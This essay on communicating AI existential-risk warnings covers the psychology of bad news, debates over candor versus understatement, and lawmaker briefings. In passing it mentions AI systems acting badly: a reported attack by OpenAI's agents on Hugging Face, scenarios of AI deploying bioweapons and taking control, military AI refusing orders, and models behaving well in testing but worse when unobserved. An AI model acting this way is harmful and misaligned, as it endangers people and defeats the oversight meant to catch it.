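# Communicating Unwelcome Warnings About AI Risk

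## Why warnings about AI are hard to hear

Some researchers, executives and campaigners believe that AI poses an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and severe loss of human control over the future. Most of them expect the danger to come from superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all intellectual work, and not from the systems people use today. Their problem is how to warn strangers, without lying, about a catastrophe that has never happened and may never happen. Since about 1970, psychologists have studied how people give and receive bad news, but mostly with exam scores, medical results and small bets, so applying their findings to AI is extrapolation.

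On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon, who had trained AI models at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and explained why in a thread on X. He wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the end ..." Evan Hubinger, a team lead at Anthropic, publicly replied that Coxon was right. Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?* quotes Hubinger's own estimate of the chance, which is more than 10% within the next decade.

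A speaker can soften a warning about AI until nothing alarming is left. Coxon accused executives and senior researchers of choosing sensible-sounding words for the press while voicing their fear in private. Nobody outside those private conversations can check his claim, but mildly worded warnings are easy to find in print. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wrote that if AI starts to improve itself on the current path, "we're in a very bad position". Buck Shlegeris, a safety researcher, responded to the forecast by saying there was perhaps a 20% chance that within a year AI would stop his readers from living normally, because they would be dead, enslaved or caught in the collateral damage. Wennerberg (2026), in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, complained that Shlegeris had buried the threat in paragraphs of dry qualifiers.

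Blunt wording fails in a different way. When Hubinger wrote "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!", it read to the blogger Wennerberg like a fun little fact about the office. That is only one person's reaction, but he also describes an audience laughing when he asked, at a book talk by the technology critic Paris Marx, why extinction activists and data-centre protesters have so little to do with each other. Such laughter is close to pure dismissal, which means rejecting a warning without weighing its content.

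### Four meanings of "heard"

People who hear a warning may notice it, believe it, give the issue higher priority, or act. They often do some of these without the others, as happened in Coxon's case.

Jacob Coxon's post drew more than 125 million views, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*, but details were lost or misreported. According to International Business Times Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us*, people mostly shared the line about extinction, while Coxon was telling CNN that current models carry no such risk. Scripps News' *‘Gambling with our lives’* changed Hubinger's "more than 10%" to "under 10%".

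In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Gary Marcus (2026), a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI industry, accepts that people at AI companies hold this fear but rejects the fear itself. A listener can therefore believe that a speaker is sincere and still think him wrong. The interview's view count doesn't measure how much priority viewers give the warning, since someone can watch it, agree with every word, and still care more about paying the rent.

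Action was the weakest of the four. Scripps News reported that week that regulation "seems far off" and that Congress had been unwilling to rein in the technology. One thread could hardly have changed the law in a few days, but the reporters were describing a constant stream of warnings. By late November a Business Times columnist was voicing the ordinary reader's reply in *The end might be nigh. Here, have some Anthropic shares* (2026): "what am I supposed to do about that?" Anthropic had just gone public, and investors had pushed its shares 17% above the offer price. Even investors who believed the warnings could have had reason to buy, as the columnist saw, because shareholders profit if the fears are overblown and the money will not matter to anyone if they are right.

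### Who warns, and who is unconvinced

The best-known warning about AI risk is a single sentence published on May 30, 2023. In it, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation in San Francisco, called for "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" to be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among the signatories Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who won the Turing Award for their work in AI, and the heads of two leading developers, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. The sentence gives no date, probability or mechanism for extinction and proposes no policy, which presumably helped so many different people to sign. The organisers explained the format in the preamble, quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023). They wrote that people can find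 it difficult to voice concerns about the most severe risks, and that they hoped a succinct statement would open up discussion.

By 2026 the warnings had become more specific, and more of them came from inside AI companies. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in February that he expected something to go wrong with someone's AI system. In July nearly 1,400 employees of AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to regulate the technology and slow its pace. In September Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, warned that AI capabilities were advancing faster than researchers' ability to monitor and control them reliably. Paul Christiano, a board member of the OpenAI Foundation, told a lecture audience in November that an AI accident was the most likely cause of death for most people in the room.

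Other prominent people still reject all this. Marcus grants that AI already does harm and that machines will presumably become superintelligent one day. He objects that even if a superintelligent system wanted to take over, someone would still have to explain how it would get from there to killing every last human, and he says he has never seen anyone do that with care. He also thinks that a decade of such talk has mainly made the AI companies richer. These arguments address the claim itself. In a *Fortune* commentary, *The death of humanity*, Messer (2026) instead assures readers that humanity's death is not coming and that "everyone selling you that story is selling you something". That is a remark about the speakers' motives, and its truth does not depend on whether the danger is real.

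### Speakers who hold back

Warnings about AI are hard to hear partly because people are reluctant to pass on bad news. In 1970 the psychologists Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser published an experiment on this habit of keeping mum about undesirable messages, which they called the MUM effect. *Media Selection for the Delivery of Good and Bad News* (Head, Griffin and Bateman, 1984) describes the procedure. While a participant was busy with a dummy task, an experimenter came in and announced that another participant, who was absent, should call home for either good or bad news. The absent person, actually a confederate of the researchers, walked in a little later. Of the 36 participants, 35 mentioned that there was a message. When the news was good, 82% said so, compared with only 26% when it was bad, even after the confederate asked whether they knew anything else about the call.

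In a 1972 follow-up, Tesser, Rosen and a colleague varied whether the person who walked in was the one the news concerned or a bystander. With a bystander, 85% of participants explained whether the other person's news was good or bad. With the person concerned, everyone passed on good news but only half passed on bad news. If this carries over to AI, it is discouraging, because anyone who hears a warning about extinction is also one of the people it concerns.

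Speakers can also soften bad news as they deliver it. Dibble (2008), in *On the Hesitation to Share Bad News*, had participants give a friend or a stranger a score on a phony test. Those who had to report a low score waited longer before speaking, and only they questioned whether the test was any good. *Attachment Styles and Communication of Displeasing Truths* lists similar behaviors, such as adding "I think" when reporting a score. Warnings about AI often include "I think", and much of this reflects real uncertainty. Some of it may only soften the news, and listeners can't tell the difference.

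Researchers disagree about whom people are protecting when they hold back bad news. Several early experiments, most of them with strangers, suggested that speakers were protecting their own image. Dibble (2017), in *It's More Than Self-Presentation*, asked students to imagine telling a close friend about an exam result. Among the 309 students analysed, reluctance averaged 5.44 on a seven-point scale for a fail and 2.27 for a pass, and fear of distressing the friend predicted it far better than fear of blame did. The result may not hold for real conversations, since the students only imagined theirs. Self-protection has also been a motive among people working in AI. *The difficult psychology of existential risk*, a guide from PauseAI, which campaigns to halt development of the most powerful systems, quotes the AI researcher Jeff Clune saying that it was once "almost dangerous from a career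 perspective" to admit to being worried.

### Listeners who push back

People who do speak up may be liked less for it. *Shooting the Messenger* (John, Blunden and Liu, 2019) reports eleven experiments on how people see the bearers of bad news, which Warren (2019) describes in plain language in *“Shooting the messenger” is a psychological reality*. In one experiment, a research assistant picked a number from a hat to decide whether a participant won $2, and a colleague read it out. Losers rated the colleague as less likeable than winners did. In another, participants imagined getting the result of a skin biopsy. When the news was bad, they gave a lower rating to the nurse who told them, but not to the nurse who was there to book the next appointment.

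People disliked the messenger more when the bad news was unexpected, and the dislike came with suspicion of the messenger's motives. People who lost a 50-cent bet on whether a newspaper headline would have an odd or even number of words thought the assistant who told them they had lost had been hoping for that result. Participants disliked the messenger less when John and colleagues let them know that the messenger meant well.

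Coxon's treatment seems to fit this pattern. Marcus, who disagrees with him, describes people spreading falsehoods about how long he had worked at Anthropic and casting him, without real evidence, as a Democratic operative. Ordinary politics could also explain this. In the experiments, the colleague who read out the number had nothing to do with the draw, whereas an AI researcher who warns of extinction may have spent years building the technology he warns about. A listener who holds this against him is not making the mistake that the experimenters isolated.

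Pressure is a separate obstacle. The psychologist Jack Brehm argued in *A Theory of Psychological Reactance* (1966) that people who feel someone restricting their freedom become motivated to restore it, often by doing or believing the opposite. James Pennebaker and Deborah Sanders tested this ten years later, in *American Graffiti*, by hanging signs in university lavatories. Some signs forbade writing on the walls and others politely asked people not to. The stern signs collected more graffiti, especially those bearing the name of a senior official. The parallel with AI warnings is loose because they are mostly claims rather than orders, but many end by telling people to stop building AI, quit their jobs or call their senator. The Center for AI Safety's *How to discuss AI Risks* says that people "naturally shut down" when a speaker treats them as potential converts. It cites no study for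 this, though reactance would predict it.

People also judge evidence by whether they like its conclusion. In a study reported in *Motivated Inference* (1987), the social psychologist Ziva Kunda gave men and women an article claiming that caffeine endangered women's health. Women who drank a lot of coffee found the article less convincing than women who drank little. Coffee drinking made no such difference among men, whom the article did not threaten. In *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990), Kunda argued that people reach the conclusion they want only when they can find reasons for it that look respectable.

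In an interview quoted by PauseAI, Yoshua Bengio was asked why he had not thought about the danger earlier. He said that it is hard for one's ego to accept that decades of one's own work might be very dangerous, and that he had not wanted to think about it too much. Such admissions are rare. Campaigners attribute similar motives to other people, which is less reliable. PauseAI holds that people call the warnings a cult or a conspiracy primarily because those explanations are comforting. That may be true, but Wennerberg suspects the doomsayers of taking a secret pleasure in the apocalypse, and neither claim about motives helps anyone decide whether Marcus is right about the missing step.

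### What AI adds

A warning about human extinction is harder to take in than a doctor's bad news, because patients have heard of cancer, while human extinction has no precedent. PauseAI points out that many people have predicted the end of the world and all of them have been wrong so far, so it is sensible for a listener to doubt the AI warning too. However, the record can only contain failed predictions of extinction, because nobody would survive to record a correct one.

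People associate warnings about AI with films. Marx has called the extinction scenarios a "science fictional storyline", and PauseAI complains that fiction has taught audiences to expect a hateful robot and a hero who beats it. A speaker who leaves out how the catastrophe would happen faces the objection that nobody ever explains it, but if he includes it, the warning sounds like a film. The AI Futures Project's scenario, for example, has quiet-spreading bioweapons and drones that kill the survivors.

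People who know the technology also disagree about the risk. Hubinger's figure is above 10% in ten years, Shlegeris gave about 20% within one year for a somewhat broader set of disasters, and Marcus tells viewers not to worry about extinction by 2030. A layperson cannot settle this disagreement, and anyone who wants to dismiss or embrace the warning can cite a qualified person as the kind of respectable reason Kunda describes.

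Some of the loudest warnings about AI come from the companies that build it, which leads many people to take them for marketing. In his thread, Coxon asked, "if they truly believe this, why are they still building it?" He answered that many at OpenAI have not absorbed the stakes, while Anthropic's staff understand them but think that no one else will act responsibly, so they must get there first. That explanation may be accurate, but it is a lot to ask a stranger to accept in the first minute of a conversation.

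### A test for manipulation

A speaker who knows all this could exploit it by hiding a motive, playing up a fear or leaving out whatever the audience resists. Everyone who speaks in public chooses words with the listener in mind, and doing so is not itself dishonest. We can tell most of the honest cases from the dishonest ones by asking whether the speaker would mind if the listener knew why the message was put this way. Earlier versions of this test appear in Kant's *Perpetual Peace* (1795), which condemned political plans that can succeed only in secret, and Sissela Bok's *Lying* (1978), which asked whether a deception could be defended openly to reasonable people.

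One test of a speaker's honesty is whether she could explain her choice of framing to the audience without anyone feeling tricked. A campaigner who opens with job losses at a union meeting because the members already know about them passes, since she could say so from the platform. She would fail, even if everything she said were true, if she cared only about extinction, never mentioned it because it would lose her the audience, and would be mortified if someone read out her private emails. Shlegeris probably passes easily, since he could explain every qualifier in his long paragraphs. But passing the test has no bearing on whether anyone listens.

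PauseAI's *Communication Strategy* is a harder case. The group tells its members to make individuals feel responsible and to show emotion, because seeing emotion gives others permission to feel it. Publishing these instructions counts in its favour. But a passer-by talking to a volunteer in the street has not read them, so it still matters whether the volunteer would be comfortable explaining the technique to that person.

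Speakers who are shameless or have fooled themselves pass the test easily, so it works best as a check that honest people run on their own drafts. It also applies to understatement. If Coxon is right that executives sound calmer in the press than they feel, and they would not want their audience to know why, their reassuring tone fails the test just as a scare story would.

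## Deciding how much of what you believe to say

Before a speaker chooses her words, she has to decide how much of her view to share. Suppose she thinks superintelligence will probably kill everyone if companies build it soon, and she has half an hour with a senator. She could tell him that, or she could spend the time on terrorists using chatbots to design bioweapons, a danger she also believes in and he will find easier to accept. Every sentence of the milder version may be true. People who work on AI policy have argued over this choice for years, mostly among themselves on web forums, and their evidence is largely anecdotal.

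### The argument for saying all of it

Nate Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has long warned about superintelligence. In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, Soares (2025) tells people who fear the technology to say so loudly and often, especially if they work in policy. He was also asking readers to pre-order *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with his colleague Eliezer Yudkowsky, so he had a stake in the claim that the public was ready for it.

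Soares begins by arguing that listeners are good at reading social cues, so a speaker who seems ashamed of believing that AI could kill everyone invites them to treat the belief as shameful. They are more likely to take it seriously if she talks about it as a plainly serious threat. Soares thinks that ashamed speakers warn of extinction bluntly but apologetically, get a poor response, and wrongly conclude that nobody wants to hear about it. He may be right about some of them, but his theory is hard to refute because he can blame any poor response on the speaker's nerves.

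Soares then points to the mismatch between a huge fear and a small request. Someone who expects everyone to die but asks only for an annual report sounds odd, and he thinks people notice. In *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, a question-and-answer page for the book, he adds that when a speaker argues about dangers she considers secondary, her arguments tend to come out slightly wrong, for the same reasons she considers those dangers secondary. The listener decides that she is either confused or hiding something.

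The official may also already have bigger worries than the speaker voices. Soares describes a dinner in late 2024 at which he encouraged the other guests to speak their minds to an elected official. The boldest warning anyone gave was that future AIs might help Iran with nuclear material. The official replied that they were worried AI would start improving itself and wipe humanity "completely off the map", perhaps starting within three years.

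Soares thinks the drawbacks of raising the milder topic outweigh the benefits, even if people receive it well. A law against deepfakes would not stop anyone from building a superintelligence, and there may not be time to lead people up to the subject over several years. An adviser who talks only about bioweapons this year will also be less credible next year when she says that everyone is on track to die.

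Courage in Soares's sense is about what you say, and it doesn't require rudeness. He suggests a polite version in which the speaker tells the senator that he doesn't have to agree, that this is her best understanding of the evidence, and that they can meanwhile work together where their interests overlap.

### Plain and evasive sentences

When readers asked what he meant, Soares gave examples. The table paraphrases them and adds what each speaker believes.

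| The speaker says | The speaker believes | Soares's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The race to superintelligence is ridiculously risky and humanity shouldn't be in it | The same | Plain |
| This is no tiny risk; it is your most likely cause of death | The same | Plain |
| Nobody should be allowed to race to superintelligence, but I'm building it because I think I'll do it better than the next person | The same | Plain |
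| We can all agree it would be bad if terrorists made bioweapons with AI | Superintelligence is the pressing danger | Evasive |
| Even if you think the chance is very small, the stakes make it worth your attention | The danger is substantial | Evasive |
| In unlikely but extreme cases these companies endanger civilization, and they should manage those tail risks | The danger is substantial | Evasive |

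The verdict depends on the middle column. A biologist who worries more about engineered viruses than about superintelligence could say the sentence about bioweapons with complete candor. A transcript alone will therefore rarely show whether someone was being evasive, and speakers themselves are best placed to apply Soares's distinction.

His litmus test for them is whether they have conveyed "the real core of the situation and its direness as you perceive it". They need not cause as much alarm as they can. He adds that someone who thinks disaster fairly unlikely only because she expects humanity to come to its senses still has to say that the present course leads to disaster.

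One commenter noticed that the plain examples are mostly statements about what "I" think, while the evasive ones tell the listener what "we can all agree" on or what deserves their attention. If that difference matters, some of the advantage of plain speech comes from putting less pressure on the listener to agree, rather than from boldness, which fits the research on reactance.

### Objections from people who share the worry

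Buck Shlegeris, whose dry qualifiers had annoyed Wennerberg, replied that a speaker should not act as if a claim is obvious when her listener finds it contentious. The listener will wonder whether she thinks he is an idiot or is herself an ideologue, and he loses an easy opening to say that the claim isn't obvious to him. Shlegeris would state the worry plainly and signal which parts are harder to accept. He treats "AI is a huge deal" as easier to believe than "the AI might want to take our stuff", and he tries to reflect that in his tone.

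Soares accepted most of this. He said he had been thinking of people who argue among themselves over whether the risk is 25% or above 90%, and then sound hesitant in front of an official even though they are all sure that the race is reckless. Shlegeris doubted that this happened much.

Another commenter warned that talk of small probabilities can sound like a trick. In the philosophical thought experiment called Pascal's mugging, a stranger asks for your wallet and promises a reward so vast that even a tiny chance that he is honest seems to justify handing it over. People regularly hear weaker versions of this argument and learn to ignore them. A speaker who says that AI deserves attention even if the chance of disaster is tiny sounds like the mugger. The commenter had read many replies to Substack posts critical of the AI safety movement, and found that readers often believed the movement's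 case rested on this argument and resented it.

Soares agreed that the argument does damage, and added that hardly anyone who has studied the question thinks the danger is really small. Other commenters corrected him with counterexamples, including the researcher Quintin Pope, who one commenter recalled had put the risk at around 1%. Someone who believes the risk is 1% has to say so, even if she sounds like Pascal's mugger. She can add that nobody would board an aeroplane with a 1% chance of crashing.

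People with milder views also don't have to endorse the title of Soares's book. One commenter, who disagrees with him about a good deal, advised speakers to find the position they can state without flinching, which might be only that AI could really cause an existential catastrophe and society should do more about it. Another commenter had pre-ordered the book without believing its title.

Some honest views are too complicated for a slogan. A commenter arguing from an estimate of about 25% declined to say that the race "is ridiculous and should stop", because a badly designed stop could make things worse. The commenter cited Iranian leftists who were confident that the Shah's regime should end but had not considered the different ways it might end. Another participant answered that people with such positions often tell outsiders only that stopping is naive, and forget to mention that they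 would stop if they could do it well. The first commenter admitted making this mistake. Someone with this view could say, "I wish nobody were doing this, and I don't yet know of a way to stop it that I trust."

### Whether understatement is lying

Soares calls understatement cowardly. Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour, who worked together at the AI company Conjecture, had already called it lying in *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy* (2023). They complained that many people they talked to hid their beliefs in public and excused this as part of "an inside game". In their view, anyone who says things mainly to mislead others about her beliefs, in order to gain influence, is "lying for personal gain".

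The charge depends on what counts as a lie. Alfour, in *On Lies and Liars*, defines it as communication that predictably makes people more wrong about the world, or about what the speaker believes. This includes omission, misdirection and even accidents, although he allows people to lie about their private lives or to a murderer at the door. By this definition, the half hour on bioweapons is a lie if the senator predictably leaves thinking that bioweapons are his visitor's main worry.

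In the comments on *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy*, one reader called the post misleading and needlessly adversarial, and acknowledged being friendly with many of the groups it attacked. In *Integrity in AI Governance and Advocacy*, OliviaJ agreed with the post that people who don't state their full beliefs make honesty harder for everyone else, but the talk of lying and cowardice felt wrong to her. She said that moving to Washington had made her more sympathetic to those who work with government.

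Alfour's definition counts as liars some people whom most of us would call discreet. A civil servant who works on biosecurity may never mention superintelligence because nobody has asked her about it. If a senator asks whether bioweapons are her main worry and she says yes when they aren't, she is lying by anyone's definition. Until he asks, the better test of her honesty is whether she would mind him knowing why she chose to talk about bioweapons.

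### The case for asking for less

Incremental requests are more defensible than the word "cowardice" suggests. A modest law can do some good on its own. Lawmakers who would never vote to halt the development of superintelligence may vote to require safety reports, and those reports could later give them reasons to go further. A stronger bill gives opponents more to attack and loses supporters who wanted only a small step. A speaker who is unsure what the remedy should be also has good reason to ask for information first.

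These reasons support making a small request, but she doesn't have to hide the fear behind it. She can say that the technology may kill everyone, that the bill deals with a small part of the problem, and that she hopes he will vote for it anyway. Soares's complaint about fishiness applies much less to a speaker who explains the mismatch herself.

Some advocates go further and understate the belief too, hoping to shift the Overton window, the range of ideas politicians can voice without seeming extreme. *You Aren't in Charge of the Overton Window* objects that this plan requires predicting a complex, adaptive system, and that knowing how people respond to a single statement is far from enough to do that. The same doubt applies to Soares's prediction that bluntness will widen the window. But a candid speaker who gets the tactics wrong has still told people the truth, rather than misinforming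 them for no gain by understating her view.

A former PauseAI worker, replying to Soares's essay, described trying the milder route on the theory that people who joined for any reason would later come to care about extinction risk, as people who give up meat for the climate often come to care about animals. The organisers of Artists Against Generative AI, a Facebook group with 80,000 members, agreed to share PauseAI's material, but nobody took it up. Media campaigns on copyright got little attention. The worker now wants to lead with extinction in everything, including protests about narrower issues, such as Google DeepMind breaking a safety commitment. This is one campaigner's memory of a few failures, and the worker admits not knowing why they failed.

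### Two readings of a vetoed bill

SB 1047 was a California bill on the safety of the most powerful AI models. Soares says it more or less required AI companies to file annual safety reports, which slightly understates it, since it would also have let the state's attorney general sue developers over catastrophic harm. He had advised friends who helped draft the bill to name the extinction threat and demand strong regulation, but they kept the text milder. The legislature weakened it further and passed it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

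One of the drafters took this as proof that Soares's advice was completely wrong, arguing that the bill had been slightly too controversial and that diluting it a little more might have saved it. Soares concluded that the message had never got through. He quotes Senator Ted Cruz saying that regulation would put America behind China, and J.D. Vance saying that it would entrench the big technology companies. He thinks both men saw an ordinary fight over regulating an ordinary industry, and that a request for annual reports gave them no reason to see it differently.

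Soares concedes that he and his friend each saw the veto as confirming their own opinion, so it could not settle the matter. Cruz and Vance are weak evidence anyway, because they are national politicians who had no vote on a California bill. A commenter asked the harder question of who would have switched from opposing the bill to supporting it if it had been stronger. The AI companies and investors who lobbied against it surely would not have.

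Soares replied that he had not promised a win. He remembers telling the drafters that a blunt bill would be less likely to pass but would do more for public debate, though he allows that hindsight may have made this memory more flattering. So the two friends were partly arguing about different goals. Later events support the drafter on the goal of passing something. In September 2025 Newsom signed SB 53, a lighter bill by the same state senator, Scott Wiener, which mainly makes large developers publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Nobody knows what a bill that openly mentioned extinction would have done for public debate in 2024.

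### Who praised the book

Soares considers the advance praise for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* solid evidence that people are ready for blunt talk. By his account, he and Yudkowsky sent cold emails to famous people such as Barack Obama and Oprah Winfrey and got few replies. Most of the elected officials and people working in AI they asked declined to comment, although some of the officials praised the book in private. Of about seven national security professionals they approached, five praised it strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. They also used remote personal connections to reach people like the economist Ben Bernanke and the actor Stephen Fry, and most of this group endorsed the book. Soares can't give a response rate for the group because the table of attempts "quickly devolved into chaos".

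Five out of seven is impressive, and even a hand-picked list shows that such readers exist. But people could endorse the book without fully agreeing with it. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who had run the Pentagon's AI centre, gave the qualified endorsement. He wrote that he was sceptical that AI's current path would lead to extinction, but still recommended guarding against the worst case. No one sent the same people a milder book to see whether they would have liked it better. The evidence is weakest for members of Congress, who matter most for legislation, because none of those who praised the book privately had agreed to do so in public. The drafter of SB 1047 who had argued with Soares said that the endorsements were "slightly breaking" their picture of what Washington would tolerate, but remained unsure whether the bill should have been bolder.

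By 2026 some members of Congress were voicing fears of this kind without prompting from Soares. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (Office of Rep. Dave Min, 2026) reproduces a news report of a House subcommittee roundtable in April. Eli Crane, a Republican from Arizona, asked the panel whether "we might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction". Others worried about chatbots handling government data, pornographic deepfakes, the energy that AI uses, and military systems that might refuse to kill. Eric Burlison of Missouri compared a panellist's automated factories to Star Trek and asked how congressional districts could attract AI firms. A speaker will often be right to assume that officials are already worried, but they may not be worried about the same thing as she is.

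The mood hardened in September. IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* reports that Senator Josh Hawley demanded answers from OpenAI about its agents' attack on the AI company Hugging Face, and that Senator Bernie Sanders was planning a bill to ban the development of superintelligence. It is hard to credit this change to people speaking bravely, because real incidents had happened in the meantime. A critic of Soares had similarly argued in 2025 that opinion in Washington had moved almost entirely because AI had become more capable. Soares replied that staffers had received him well as early as the summer of 2023.

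### What happened when campaigners briefed lawmakers

The largest trial of blunt talk with politicians comes from ControlAI, a non-profit that wants governments to prohibit superintelligence. Andrea Miotti (2026) says in *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* that the group briefed over 200 parliamentarians between December 2024 and January 2026 and won the support of more than 110 UK lawmakers, and that about half of the UK lawmakers it briefed signed up. These figures are the group's own. The sign-up rate can't be calculated from the two totals, because ControlAI also briefed lawmakers in Canada and Germany and some British supporters signed without a meeting.

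Leticia García Martínez led most of the British briefings and has published two accounts of them. When ControlAI first showed its campaign statement to MPs and their staff, they told her that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". The earlier account, *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (García Martínez, 2025), reports that one in three of the lawmakers she met had signed the statement.

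She begins with the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement and hands over the list of signatories. She learned not to open with the bare claim that AI poses an extinction risk, because the listener asks "How so?" and she, a stranger from a campaign group, then has to prove it on her own authority. A lawmaker who reads the names sometimes remarks that even Bill Gates is there, and becomes curious about what worried them. She then explains how developers build these systems and why they understand them so poorly. She avoids jargon and keeps the points few and memorable, because an MP who signs will have to defend the decision in his own words.

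The later account, García Martínez's *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, covers 140 introductory briefings, 126 with parliamentarians in person and the rest with staff alone. She had expected meetings with Conservative and Labour politicians to feel quite different, but a lawmaker's background mattered more than party. She gives everyone the same message, partly because people find out when a campaigner tells each side something different. She also distrusts confident delivery, because lawmakers already hear it from many lobbyists. She recommends saying how certain you are of each claim and admitting when a question is outside your expertise.

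ControlAI's campaign, the most successful candid campaign on record, is only a partial test of bluntness. Its statement uses the frightening word "extinction", but relies on the authority of the Nobel Prize winners, scientists and chief executives who have called that risk a global priority. In its own voice, it says that superintelligence would compromise national and global security. It makes the fairly incremental request of binding regulation for the most powerful systems and doesn't mention the prohibition that ControlAI wants. García Martínez explains that the group focused more directly on a ban as lawmakers came to understand the issue.

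In May 2026 lgonza and a co-author compared ControlAI's British campaign with eight others. Both belong to Torchbearer Community, which collaborates with ControlAI and which some ControlAI staff helped to found, and ControlAI was able to comment on a draft. They openly say that their assessment is "outside" only in a loose sense. By then ControlAI had 125 signatories, 93 at Westminster and the rest in the devolved legislatures, after sixteen months of work by about three full-time parliamentary staff, or roughly 94 signatories a year. The People's Pledge, which campaigned for a referendum on EU membership, signed up 87 MPs in about a year with well-connected founders and a sympathetic press. Zero Hour, a small climate group, averaged about 45 parliamentarians a year.

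The comparison supports the claim that ControlAI recruited quickly, but it can't separate the effect of the method from the skill of the people who used it. Although lgonza and the co-author acknowledge that some signatories might have reached similar views anyway, they still call ControlAI the major contributor because they found no comparable group of lawmakers in any other country. They also point out that signatures aren't policy. Two debates in the House of Lords followed the campaign. In March 2026, a group of MPs proposed an amendment that would let ministers order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency, but the Commons had not yet considered it.

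No lawmakers got the same briefing without the extinction risk, so nobody knows whether mentioning extinction won signatures or merely failed to prevent them. The sign-up rate, 48.5% on lgonza's figures, also describes only politicians who had agreed to a meeting about AI. García Martínez was advised at the start that no politician would sign, and the campaign did disprove that.

### Putting the uncertainty into words

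A speaker who decides to state her whole view still has to say how sure she is, and words alone convey this badly. In 1951 American intelligence analysts wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who had helped to produce the estimate, recalled in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that he had meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour. When he asked the colleagues who had approved the phrase, they gave figures from 20% to 80%. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change now ties its phrases to numbers, so that "very likely" means a probability of at least 90%.

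A numerical estimate of AI risk can sound like a measurement, but there are no past superintelligences from which to count disasters. Someone who puts the risk at 15% is reporting a degree of belief, meaning that she would find the catastrophe about as surprising as rolling a six. A brief explanation of this tells people where the figure came from. People will still misreport it, as Scripps News did with Hubinger's estimate.

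A speaker who gives a range should say what it represents, or it won't help the listener. "Between 5% and 30%" could mean that informed people disagree that much, or that one person is unsure. In the second case, she could still name a single figure at which she would bet, and the width of the range shows how easily new evidence would change her mind.

The condition attached to an estimate can matter as much as the estimate. Suppose a speaker believes the chance of existential catastrophe is 15% if AI development continues unimpeded and 2% if governments step in. She also thinks there is a 60% chance that it will continue unimpeded. Her overall estimate is 0.6 × 15% + 0.4 × 2%, or just under 10%. She would overstate how likely she thinks the catastrophe is if she said "15%" without the condition. But saying only "10%" would conceal how dangerous she thinks the present course is, which is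 the evasion Soares had in mind when he wrote about optimists.

Many speakers worry that admitting doubt will make people trust them less. Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues tested this in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (2020), which reports five experiments, including one on the BBC News website, with 5,780 participants in total. Participants read factual claims on subjects such as immigration and global warming, with or without a statement of how uncertain the figure was. They noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the figure and its source fell only slightly, and mostly when the uncertainty was expressed in words instead of numbers.

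That is mildly encouraging for someone who would rather say "10 to 20%" than "a real possibility". However, the experiments dealt with uncertainty about existing facts, and people are used to seeing a margin of error around something like a migration figure. A campaigner's personal estimate of the chance of human extinction is much stranger, and her listeners may distrust the estimate itself, whatever range she puts around it.

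### One estimate for three audiences

The estimate "15%, if development continues unimpeded" is too vague to say to anyone because it doesn't name the outcome or the period, and "unimpeded" could mean several things. Suppose the speaker means human extinction or permanent loss of control within twenty years, if governments pass no new restrictions and the companies don't agree to slow down. She might say the following.

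- **At a residents' meeting:** "If nobody reins in the companies building AI, I think there's about a one-in-seven chance that within twenty years it kills us all or takes control from us for good."
- **To a lawmaker considering a reporting bill:** "Without new restrictions or a slowdown by the companies, I'd put the chance of extinction or permanent loss of control at about 15% over twenty years, which is my judgement and not a measurement, and this bill would lower it only a little."
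- **To engineers at an AI company:** "Assuming no regulation and no coordinated slowdown, I'm at roughly 15% for extinction or permanent loss of control within twenty years, mostly because we can't tell whether a model that behaves well in testing will still behave well when it could get away with something worse."

The speaker gives all three audiences the same probability, outcome and condition, so a reporter who attended every meeting would find no inconsistency. She changes only her vocabulary and what she adds. She tells the lawmaker what his vote would achieve and gives the engineers a technical reason that they can dispute. She gives the residents neither, and she doesn't tell them that other informed people give much lower or higher figures, so she should be ready to say so when someone asks.

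She can't tell the residents that AI is going to kill everyone, because she thinks it probably won't. She also can't describe the danger to the lawmaker as some tail risks to manage, because she thinks 15% is too high to be a tail risk. Comparing the odds to Russian roulette would be nearly accurate, at one in six, but she would have to be willing to admit that she chose the comparison for its effect. Anyone who repeats her estimate is likely to drop the condition first, so it's better to put it at the start of the sentence, where it is harder to cut.

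## Listening first, and letting people vent

A listener may be too angry to take in even an honest estimate, perhaps because he has lost work to AI or a campaigner lectured him last month. Listening first is the usual advice in guides for campaigners, and Peter Sandman, an American risk communication consultant, has given one of the fullest accounts of why it might help. He started out helping activists alarm people, then for several decades earned most of his income helping companies calm their critics.

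### Hazard and outrage

Risk professionals traditionally measure risk by multiplying how bad an outcome would be by how likely it is. In *Risk=Hazard+Outrage*, a class for public health students, Sandman (2024) calls this product hazard and adds a second component, outrage, which is how upset people are, whether angry, afraid or miserable. Across many risks, he says, the correlation between hazard and outrage is about 0.2, so the real danger explains only about 4% of the variation in how upset people get. Outrage and *perceived* hazard correlate at about 0.7, which accounts for roughly half the variation.

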